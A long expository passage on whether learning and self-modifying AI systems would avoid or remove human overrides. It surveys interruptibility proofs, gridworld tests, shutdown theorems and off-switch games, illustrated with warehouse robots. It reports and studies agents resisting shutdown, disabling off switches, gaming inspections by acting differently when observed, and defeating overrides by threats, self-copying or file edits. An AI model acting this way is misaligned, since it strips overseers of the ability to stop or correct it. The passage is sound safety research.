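Orseau and Armstrong use a small example, set here in a warehouse, to prove that the difference matters. A robot can take a route through a crossing and earn 1 per step, or take a detour and earn 0.9 per step. Supervisors sometimes make it wait at the crossing, and it earns 0 for that step. Nobody interrupts it on the detour. The discount is 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one before.

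Without interruptions, the crossing is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the detour is worth nine-tenths of that, or 1.8. Suppose interruptions take effect half the time. The second step then earns 0.5 on average instead of 1, so the crossing is worth at most 1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.75. This counts only the first possible interruption, and later ones would lower the value further.

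| Route | Nobody interrupts | Interruptions take effect half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Through the crossing | 2 | At most 1.75 |
| The detour | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A Sarsa robot therefore switches to the detour, where its supervisors can no longer interrupt it. A Q-learning robot still values the crossing at 2 and keeps using it, even though it would earn more reward on the detour while the interruptions continue.

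Suppose, for example, that the robot already estimates that driving on from the crossing is worth 2 and waiting there is worth 1. It arrives, earns 1, and a supervisor makes it wait. Q-learning moves its estimate for this route towards 1 + (0.5 × 2) = 2, as though the robot had driven on. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 1 + (0.5 × 1) = 1.5. Q-learning still records that waiting earns less than driving, but the wait doesn't lower its estimate for the route.

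Sarsa is easily fixed by making its update use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this variant, called Safe-Sarsa, and Q-learning are both safely interruptible under certain assumptions.

### What the proof assumes

The robot must keep trying every action in every situation forever, and must always be able to get from any situation to any other. A real robot can't do this, because it might drive off a loading dock while experimenting. The guarantee also describes the result of learning for an unlimited time, so the warehouse company can't use it to predict how its robots will behave after a month.

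If a supervisor stopped the robot every time it approached the crossing, the robot would never learn what lies beyond. Because the proof relies on unlimited exploration, it requires the robot to ignore some interruptions while it is learning, though fewer over time. Under one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong give, the chance of ignoring an interruption on the *n*th visit to a situation can be as high as 1/√*n*, which is one in 10 on the hundredth visit and one in 100 on the ten-thousandth. The designer can multiply these chances by a small constant, which slows exploration, but can't set them to zero. An emergency stop that the robot might ignore is unacceptable. The company could let robots ignore interruptions in simulation or behind a fence, and everywhere else use a stop that always works.

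The proof also depends on the robot recording each interruption as an action it took itself. In the rain example, the shutdown comes from outside, and the robot ends up indoors whatever it chose. Q-learning would learn from that outcome as readily as Sarsa would.

Finally, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has given the robot a correct reward. This may be the hardest assumption to meet, since people often interrupt a robot because its reward is wrong. For example, the robots that squeezed past people did so because their reward favoured speed. A supervisor could repeatedly interrupt a safely interruptible robot for this, and it would still squeeze past the next person, because it does not learn from interruptions. The operator would have to correct the reward and send the correction through the update gate.

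Orseau and Armstrong prove that a weaker version of the result, in which the loss vanishes on average, extends beyond simple learners to an ideal agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent system must resist shutdown. The counterexample is valid, but nobody could build this agent because no computer can carry out the calculations it needs.

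They leave two questions open. The first is whether all learning methods can be made safe in this way, including those that search directly for a good policy. The second is how a system should handle interruptions it knows about in advance, such as a shutdown at two every morning. A robot should prepare for that shutdown by putting down its crate, so it can't act as if the shutdown will never come.

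### When robots learn from each other's interruptions

In a fleet, one robot's interruptions also affect the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. Bob, in the car behind, never interrupts his. But Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. It loses a little reward for being too close but gains more by travelling faster. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it when he sees snow on the road.

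Making each car safely interruptible on its own would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from what happens to Adam's. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose instead that the robots must keep exploring and that, for any given situation and set of actions, what each robot learns must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

Q-learning meets this requirement if every robot observes what all the others do and keeps an estimate for each combination of actions. With 10 robots and four possible actions each, there are more than a million combinations in every situation, and with 1,000 robots there are far too many to store.

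Interruptions can distort what is learned by robots that track only their own actions. The proof uses two robots that earn a reward only when they make the same choice, say between a left and a right lane. Suppose the second robot prefers the right lane but picks at random 10% of the time. The first robot then finds it in the left lane on 5% of attempts. If interruptions send the second robot to the right lane 90% of the time, this falls to 0.5%. The first robot will learn that the left lane hardly ever earns a reward, and it cannot tell that a supervisor caused the drop.

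El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling every robot when a supervisor has interrupted any of them, and discarding all the robots' data from that step. This works for a small group. If each robot spends 1% of its steps interrupted, independently of the others, a group of 10 keeps about 90% of its data, but a fleet of 1,000 keeps only about one step in 23,000. The company could discard data only from robots near the interruption, but the proof doesn't cover that method.

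Discarding data can also mislead a learner. If supervisors stop a robot only when a manoeuvre is already going wrong, the remaining records make the manoeuvre look safer than it is. The proof avoids this by assuming that the chance of an interruption depends on the situation and the action, not on how the action turns out. A human supervisor would find it hard to follow that rule, since supervisors watch so that they can step in when things turn out badly.

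### Two tests that pull in opposite directions

These proofs concern learners that store their estimates in tables. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested neural-network learners in tiny grid worlds. Two of the tests are relevant to this proposal, one about interruption and the other about self-modification.

In the off-switch test, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route runs through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruptions. Pressing the button takes a few extra steps but removes the risk of missing the 50 points. The agent therefore scores highest by pressing it, although the desired behaviour is to leave it alone.

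An algorithm called A2C, which adjusts its policy according to the results of its own actions, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not, which is what Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But Leike and colleagues first had to change Rainbow's code slightly, so that it learned from the action the agent performed during an interruption instead of the one it had proposed. In practice, a programmer could easily fail to meet the assumption about the robot's records.

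In the second test, the agent walks towards gold worth 50 points and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks, 90% of its later moves are random, and it takes much longer to reach the gold. By drinking, the agent modifies itself without editing its code. Rainbow drank the whisky. When Leike and colleagues replaced Rainbow's Q-learning rule with Sarsa's, it learned to walk around the flask.

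So the learner that did better on interruption did worse on self-modification. But the comparison was incomplete. Leike and colleagues didn't test A2C on the whisky, which affects a kind of exploration A2C doesn't use, and they reported no off-switch result for the Sarsa version. They also left out the worst quarter of their training runs to reduce variation in the results.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, filled the gap by running four algorithms on both tests. Their "virtual" Sarsa works like Safe-Sarsa, and their "empirical" Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. A third algorithm, evolution strategies, tries many variants of a whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward.

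| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Every algorithm passed one test and failed the other. To make learning easier, Langlois and Everitt had shrunk the whisky world and biased the drunken moves away from the gold. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa also switched between strategies on the off-switch test, which they think unstable training caused. Still, the pattern matches their theory's prediction. In both tests, something changes the agent's actions after it has chosen them. An algorithm that ignores such changes will leave the off switch alone, but it will also drink the whisky, because it evaluates drinking as if the agent would then walk straight to the gold.

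Leike and colleagues attributed the results to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy", like Sarsa) or the best policy it could follow ("off-policy", like Q-learning). Langlois and Everitt dispute this because virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. The results depend instead on which next action each algorithm uses in its update rule.

A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour on both tests by deciding which changes the algorithm should ignore. The robot would record a supervisor's interruption as its own action but treat the effect of the whisky as part of the world, like a slippery floor. But someone has to sort the changes in advance, which is feasible for a stop button and a worn steering motor and much harder for a system that keeps finding new ways to change itself.

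### Learning to pass an inspection

A robot can avoid interruptions by going where nobody interrupts it, or by disabling the switch. It can also make its policy look harmless to whoever decides whether to interrupt. Langlois and Everitt built a small test that allows both kinds of avoidance.

The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either, it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while the exploit earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy uses the exploit there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

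Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and used the exploit everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. Ordinary Sarsa moved to the simulation, where no one would abort its work. Evolution strategies produced the policy with the highest reward, which used the exploit in reality but not in the simulation. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that got caught are preferable, even though they earned the least, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. An update gate that tests candidates in simulation is much like this supervisor. If the warehouse company includes the gate's test results in the reward that trains the next candidate, it may be training its robots to pass inspections. It is safer to use a failed test to find out what is wrong with the reward.

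### What carries over to language models

Developers usually train language models with methods other than Q-learning or Sarsa. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning it adjusts the policy directly. Leike and colleagues describe unmodified policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

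Because GRPO compares the total scores of whole attempts, it probably responds to interruptions more like evolution strategies than like Q-learning. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 if a supervisor stops it, which happens half the time. If it first disables the stop, it always finishes, but the delay reduces its score to 0.9. Attempts that leave the stop enabled average 0.5, so training would reinforce disabling it, provided the agent ever tried that. Leaving the stopped attempts out of the training data would remove this advantage, since the remaining attempts with the stop enabled would all score 1. But it would bring back the problem of making risky methods look safe.

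Experiments with language models have not yet settled the question. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models on text versions of the gridworlds without training them on the tasks. The models received only the grid, their position and the available moves. The hidden score for the off-switch test has a maximum of about 40. GPT-4.1-mini scored −46, GPT-5-mini −18 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking 41.

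Qwen's score looks excellent, but its written reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect. It walked straight in, and when the interruption took effect, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up". It hadn't understood that it was being interrupted, so it didn't resist. A company that tested only whether its robots obeyed a stop command could likewise assume that they accepted interruption when they had only failed to recognize it.

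All four models did well on the whisky test. These results don't show what models learn from interruptions, because Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any model on either test. They did use GRPO to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on four of the other gridworlds. The most relevant is the absent supervisor test, in which the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score deducts the points whether or not the supervisor is there.

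Before training, the models did badly on both the visible and hidden scores, with no such gap between them. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 points on the visible score and about 25 on the hidden score. It had learned to take the shortcut when nobody was there to penalise it. Çağatan and Zhao tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a training method that gave credit for individual steps, but none of these closed the gap.

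They blame a lack of exploration. A language model can already find a rewarding route at once, and training then reinforces that route before the model has tried the safer one. Orseau and Armstrong's proof, however, assumes that the learner keeps trying everything. So even if someone designed a version of GRPO that ignored interruptions in theory, the guarantee might fail in practice.

Other recent work addresses this question less directly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that models can behave unpredictably when someone interrupts their reasoning, and sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. It suggests training them to cope with interruptions. That might help, but the training would need the same care, since a reward for coping well could also become a reward for being interrupted less. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an argument that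 training can fail to determine whether a system favours or avoids shutdown, because different goals may fit the same training rewards equally well.

To test for learned avoidance, the warehouse company could train two copies of its planning software on the same tasks, interrupt only one, and compare how often each sends robots through places where supervisors can stop them. If the interrupted copy uses those places less, it has probably learned from the interruptions. The comparison wouldn't detect software that inferred that the override was an obstacle to its tasks, because such software could remove the override without ever having been interrupted.

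## Would a system able to change itself remove the override?

Planning software that can reason about the override can work out that a stop or a rollback would get in the way of its task, even if it has never been interrupted. If it can also rewrite programs, including its own, it may be able to tamper with the override before anyone uses it.

### The argument from self-preservation

People who raise this objection rely on five premises:

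1. The system pursues a goal.
2. The override could prevent the system from achieving that goal.
3. The system understands this.
4. The system can alter the override.
5. Judged by the goal, the benefit of altering the override exceeds the cost.

If all five are true, a system that always does what best serves its goal will alter the override. Suppose the planning software's goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible this month. If a supervisor stops the fleet for a day, it delivers fewer parcels. If the software has read the stop procedure and can write to the file that contains it, deleting a line of that file is another way to increase deliveries, just as finding a shorter route is.

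The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in 2008, drawing on economists' theory of rational choice. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), Omohundro expected any efficient goal-directed system, whatever its main goal, to develop drives to become more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Nobody has to program these drives in. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on, because it can't win a game while it is off. Chin stresses that this is a by-product of pursuing a goal and doesn't require a survival instinct.

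Two of these drives bear directly on the override. A system that avoids shutdown would resist the kill switch, while one that protects its goal would resist corrections, which are the main purpose of the update gate. A system can resist one without resisting the other. The planning software might accept an hour's pause, since it can carry on afterwards, but resist a correction to its reward for speed, because the corrected software would no longer work towards the same goal.

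The argument shows that a system may have a reason to resist, but not how often systems act on that reason. The reason is hard to remove without losing something useful. The company wants its robot to be persistent, because a robot that gave up at every blocked aisle would be useless. As Chin points out, persistence becomes a problem when a system treats a human correction as one more obstacle.

### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

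*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines Omohundro's claim about goals mathematically. At every step, the agent in the model can rewrite itself in any way, including its policy and its utility function, which represents its goal by giving each situation a score between 0 and 1. This is deliberately more freedom than any real system has, because if even this agent leaves its goal alone, a less capable one should too.

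Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A Q-learning robot keeps updating its estimates, but it always uses the same rule to do so. It would be modifying itself if it rewrote that rule.

Before it makes a change, the agent adds up the scores it expects in the future, giving less weight to later ones. The result depends on whether it calculates those scores using its present goal or its future one, and on whether it takes into account how the change will affect its behaviour.

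- A **hedonistic** agent judges the future by the goal it will have then.
- An **ignorant** agent judges by its present goal, but assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now.
- A **realistic** agent judges by its present goal and foresees how the change will affect its behaviour.

Suppose a robot scores 0.8 an hour for delivering parcels, and each hour counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If it doesn't change itself, its weighted future scores add up to 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8. It could instead rewrite its goal so that every situation scores 1. It would then have no reason to deliver anything, so assume it finishes the current hour's work and then stands still.

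| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 an hour forever, which adds up to 10 with later hours discounted. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that uses a bug in its text interface to set its own score to the maximum. After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing the score back. In the worst case, it cares only about staying switched on and could be hard to stop, but it might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down.

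The ignorant agent rates the two choices equally because it predicts that it will go on delivering parcels either way. It may therefore damage itself by accident, much as the Q-learning agents did when they drank the whisky.

Only the realistic agent is safe from harmful self-change. If it rewrote its goal, it would count one hour of deliveries and then nothing, so it rates the change very poorly. Everitt and colleagues prove that any change such an agent makes will leave it acting as well as before, judged by its original goal. This supports Omohundro's argument, but only for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their present goal. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it, and it doesn't cover tampering with the evidence. A realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program to report wins it hasn't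 earned.

The same reasoning can also lead the realistic agent to resist its operator. Suppose the company wants its robots to slow down near people, and this update would cut a robot's score, measured by its old goal, from 0.8 to 0.6 an hour. The value of the robot's future would fall from 8 to 6, so blocking the update would be worth 2 points to it, or two and a half hours of deliveries. The robot judges the update by its old goal, so it can't recognize that the old goal was a mistake.

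Everitt and colleagues accept that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. They don't prove this, because their model includes only the changes an agent makes to itself, but it follows naturally from how the agent evaluates the future.

They mention two other side effects that matter for a learning system. An agent designed to learn its goal gradually from people may rewrite itself to stop learning, so that it keeps its current goal. It may also switch off its own exploration, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its score. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee about interruptions depends on endless exploration, so a learner that could edit itself might remove the condition that made it safely interruptible.

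### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is easy for MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. It has no information that people can switch it off and couldn't stop them, so its goals don't affect whether it shuts down. Once an agent can interfere with the button, whether it shuts down depends partly on its goals. Thornley means only that the agent acts as if it had goals.

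The agent has three choices. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. These choices affect only the chance of a press. The First Theorem is that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, while one that prefers the press will try to cause it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out the six conditions, which in plain words are:

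- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if chances shift between outcomes it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step and working backwards.
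- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Even a very small preference for continuing to run is enough to give a system a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose the planning software assigns a value of 10 to continuing and 9 to being shut down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the software does nothing. Leaving the button alone is then worth 9.5. If the software can cut that chance to 10%, doing so is worth 9.9, so it chooses to interfere. If it assigned exactly 10 to both outcomes, it would have no reason to interfere.

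The Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will rarely be exactly indifferent between shutting down and carrying on. A useful planner can tell that 101 parcels are better than 100. If it is exactly indifferent between shutting down now and carrying on, the prospect of one more parcel will break the tie. Thornley distinguishes this indifference from a preferential gap, in which the agent prefers neither option and may still prefer neither after a small improvement to one. Some designers hope to build agents with such gaps.

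The first result assumes that an agent loses nothing by interfering. Under the Third Theorem, which drops that assumption, agents patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to prevent or cause a later press of the override, and more patient agents will accept a larger loss.

Suppose the planning software expects a press in ten hours but can ensure it never happens by giving up some of its work before then. Each hour of work is worth 1, and without a press the software will run indefinitely.

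| Value of each hour relative to the one before | Present value of all work after hour ten | Work it would give up to prevent the press |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | Less than one hour |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | The first four hours |
| 0.99 | 90 | All ten hours |

The company could make its software value later work much less than immediate work, but the software would then be bad at its job. For example, a robot with one hour of battery left can either work for that hour or charge now and work for the next 23. If each hour is worth half as much as the one before, those 23 hours are together worth slightly less than the first, so the robot works until its battery runs out.

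Thornley leaves open the possibility of a solution. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so researchers can look for a condition that a useful agent could do without. He reports that a quick look finds none that is clearly both feasible and helpful to violate.

### What changes when someone asks the agent to stop?

The First Theorem concerns an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that this makes a big difference, and gives the example of a dog that has found something disgusting to eat. The dog wants to eat it, but drops it when its owner tells it to. An agent could likewise prefer to carry on in general but prefer to stop once someone asks.

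This might happen in two ways. The request is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that wants to avoid harm may conclude that stopping is better. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind tampering with the button after a request, which violates the last of the six conditions.

This is a good reply if the agent's goal is already roughly right. It works less well for the robots that squeezed past people to go faster. They would learn from a stop request that a stop was coming, but their goal would give the supervisor's reasons no weight. The dog example assumes that the dog has learned to listen, but the operator needs the override most when a system has learned the wrong goal.

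### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Yampolskiy bases his argument against full control on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
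| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use the exercise |

The passenger has the most control over the first car but could die in it. The last car may look after the passenger better, but they no longer decide anything. Yampolskiy thinks every arrangement gives up some safety or some control, and that people lose control as systems become more capable and autonomous.

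He offers a paradox as an argument against explicit control. If someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying, so no system can follow every possible order. But the warehouse company doesn't need its system to do that, because the override accepts only a short list of commands, such as stop, pause and roll back, and none of them contradicts itself. A command to reach a safe state is closest to implicit control, except that engineers have decided beforehand what counts as safe.

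Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by the control theorists Conant and Ashby that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People can't model a superintelligence, so he doubts they could regulate one. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to steer everything such a system does. Stopping it is easier, since a supervisor can cut power to a robot's motors without predicting its next move.

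He also quotes an objection to his own conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people are too quick to declare safe AI impossible on the grounds that a powerful enough system could edit its source code to break any constraint. Their claim covers every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it.

The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe can rewrite anything in itself and still keeps its original goal. It is a counterexample to part of the claim, because it shows that a system able to break a constraint won't necessarily try to. But that agent would also resist its operator's corrections, so it doesn't help someone who wants a system to keep its override.

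### Does the system have the wrong goal, or any goal?

Today's AI systems may not have stable goals. A language model may work towards one thing in one conversation and the opposite in the next, and some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to describe AI systems as maximising goals at all.

The argument doesn't need a long-lasting goal, though. A lack of stable goals makes a plan that takes months less likely, but removing the override could be as quick as deleting a line of a file. If the planning software gets a delivery target in the morning, it could discover that same day that the override is in the way. Even a habit might be enough. Chin reports a suggestion from Palisade Research, which studies shutdown resistance, that training models mainly for correct final answers may also teach them to work around obstacles, sometimes ignoring instructions.

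A system may also have several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that staying on can help with one of them without being best overall. If the planning software has the goal of delivering parcels but gives more weight to its supervisors' wishes, it may accept a stop. Anyone who uses the self-preservation argument therefore has to specify the system's goals and how it weighs them.

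The paper adds that a catastrophe would set back many goals, so a system might well accept a shutdown that prevented one. This matters for arguments about human extinction, the paper's subject, but it is less reassuring in a warehouse, because a robot could escape the operator's control by avoiding a rollback and keep dropping cartons without causing a catastrophe.

Nobody can directly observe which goals training has produced. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to predict how a system would behave in situations it never met in training. They assumed that every set of rewards under which it would have behaved well in training was equally likely. If one of these sets favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some place the system can keep returning to gives a set that favours staying on, provided the system is patient enough. The more such places there are,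 the smaller the share of sets that favour shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained systems carry lessons over to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal an ordinary snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This seems right, and robots trained to accept stops in 11 warehouses would probably accept them in the twelfth. But bad lessons can carry over too, so whether the robots accept stops there depends on whether the company trained them to.

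Perez reports that some language models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs in experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, compared with 15.8% misalignment on shutdown in benign scenarios tested by Chen Chen and colleagues, though the two measures differ. The newest figures, from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), are lower, with overall non-compliance with shutdown requests of 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% in three settings. The models' stated reasons included unfinished work, as expected from Omohundro's argument, and doubt that the request was genuine. The company might want some of that doubt, since Ash had too little when a stranger told it to shut down.

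### Does the override get in the way, and does the system know?

How much the override interferes with a goal depends on the command and on the goal. Pausing one robot for ten minutes hardly affects the work of a fleet of 1,000. A rollback erases everything useful the system has learned since the stored version, and a change of goal affects everything it does from then on. If a robot's only task is to empty one truck by six o'clock, stopping it at seven doesn't interfere with its goal.

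The system must also understand that the override interferes with its task. One language model in Çağatan and Zhao's test didn't resist because it didn't recognise the interruption, but a company can't count on a learning system to stay unaware of interruptions. Planning software that records why deliveries were late, for example, will eventually record that a supervisor stopped the fleet.

### Can it reach the override?

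Whether a real system that can change itself could remove the override depends on which files, accounts and machines it can reach. A robot that retrains its own grip, for example, gains no power over a timer on a separate chip. Everitt and colleagues don't distinguish between self-modification and access to an override, because they let their agent rewrite all of itself and don't model an override.

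The system may be able to defeat the override without editing it. Thornley lists other methods, including making promises or threats, copying itself to new servers and blocking people's access to its power supply. The company therefore has to ask whether the system can write to the file containing the stop procedure, and what else it could do to make a stop command fail.

Perez raises what is probably the best objection for systems in use now. A language model only produces output. If it writes a request to send an email, an ordinary program with access to the email account has to carry out the request. The operator can stop that program by revoking its password, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes. The operator can stop the robots in the same way, even if the planning model produces arguments against being switched off.

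The override works as long as the operator controls the ordinary program. If a program on the same computers as the update gate runs any script the planning software writes, the model's output can change the gate.

### When does tampering pay?

A system that could remove the override might still leave it alone because tampering is risky. Suppose the planning software estimates a 5% chance of a rollback this month that would lose it 1,000 parcels, an expected loss of 50. Tampering with the override would remove this risk, but if inspectors noticed in time, they would replace the software altogether, which it counts as a loss of 20,000 parcels. Tampering is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 50 in 20,000, or one in 400.

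With good inspection, that would deter most systems. But if the company has already decided to replace the software, and the software has that information, it will lose the 20,000 parcels anyway. Detection then adds nothing to its losses, so tampering is worthwhile if it has any chance of working. The threat of replacement also works only if the inspectors have another way to replace the software after it has disabled the override.

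## Can a system be built with no reason to remove the override?

A system that gained nothing by tampering with the override wouldn't need the threat of replacement to deter it. Researchers have proposed several ways to build one, and most start by changing the system's objective.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is designed to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot moves first and has a particular action available. It can take the action immediately, bypassing the person, or propose it and wait, which lets the person switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

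Waiting is useful to this robot because the person's decision is evidence about whether the action is good. The action is probably good if the person allows it and probably bad if they press the switch, in which case a robot whose goal is to satisfy the person's preferences does better by not acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad.

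People make mistakes, though. Suppose a warehouse robot could move a stack of cartons that blocks an aisle. With probability *p* the move is worth +10 to the company. Otherwise it is worth −10, perhaps because the stack is propping up a damaged shelf. The supervisor judges wrongly 20% of the time. Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, on average. If the robot waits for a decision, the supervisor approves 80% of good moves and 20% of bad ones, so waiting is worth 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 2.

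| Chance that the move is good | Act at once | Ask and wait | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 95% | 9 | 7.5 | 0 |

The robot asks only when *p* is between 20% and 80%. The upper limit is the supervisor's accuracy, so the robot stops asking once its confidence in its plan exceeds that accuracy. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

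In a learning system, *p* changes. Suppose the robot starts with *p* at 60%, asks, and gets approval. The supervisor approves good moves four times as often as bad ones, so the approval raises the odds that the move is good from 1.5:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%. The next time the robot meets the same kind of stack, acting at once is worth 7.1 and asking is worth 6.6. So after a single approval, the robot goes ahead without giving anyone the chance to stop it.

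The designer could make the robot permanently doubtful, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence supports is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The company could also hire better supervisors. If they were right 95% of the time, the robot would keep asking until it was 95% sure, so this would only postpone the problem.

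The model also assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. If the delay from each question lowered the payoff by 1, the robot would stop asking even a perfect supervisor once it was 90% sure. In the model, the supervisor is also the robot's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with another source might do better by disabling the switch, finding out for itself and then deciding.

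Still, this approach has an advantage for a system that learns. A robot rewarded for speed will treat a correction as an obstacle if it is certain that the reward captures what people want, but if it is unsure, it can treat the correction as evidence that they also care about something else. The same uncertainty could lead it to accept updates as well as stop commands.

### When the robot and the supervisor know different things

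In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains some code that works on only one of the two systems, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

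| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code, but can't explain what kind of code it has. On the old system, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses, which is worth 0. On the new system, running the code is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. The average over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

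The pair can do better if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it has exactly the same goals as the person, who is perfectly rational.

One remedy is to let the assistant tell the person what it has observed. Garber and colleagues prove that if it can pass on everything, always asking is as good as any other policy. But partial remedies can make the assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always asking to almost never asking. In a variant of the file example, telling the person the exact version of the operating system raises the average value from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant then asks less often.

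These are single decisions in small invented games, so they don't show how often real systems would face this choice. But robots that write thousands of notes a day can't pass all of them on to a small team. The company might well prefer an average payoff of 1 with its override intact to 1.75 without it, but a robot built only to maximise the company's payoff would choose the 1.75.

### Making the system indifferent

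Another approach, utility indifference, keeps the system's goal unchanged but cancels its reason to avoid a stop. The planning software, for example, values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 9. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for being shut down, so both outcomes are worth 10. If a large order raises the value of carrying on to 14, the bonus rises to 5, so the software still gains nothing by preventing a stop or causing one.

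Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined this idea in *Corrigibility* (2015), and they wanted more than a system that doesn't fight its off switch. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists their conditions, a corrigible system should:

- tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
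- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

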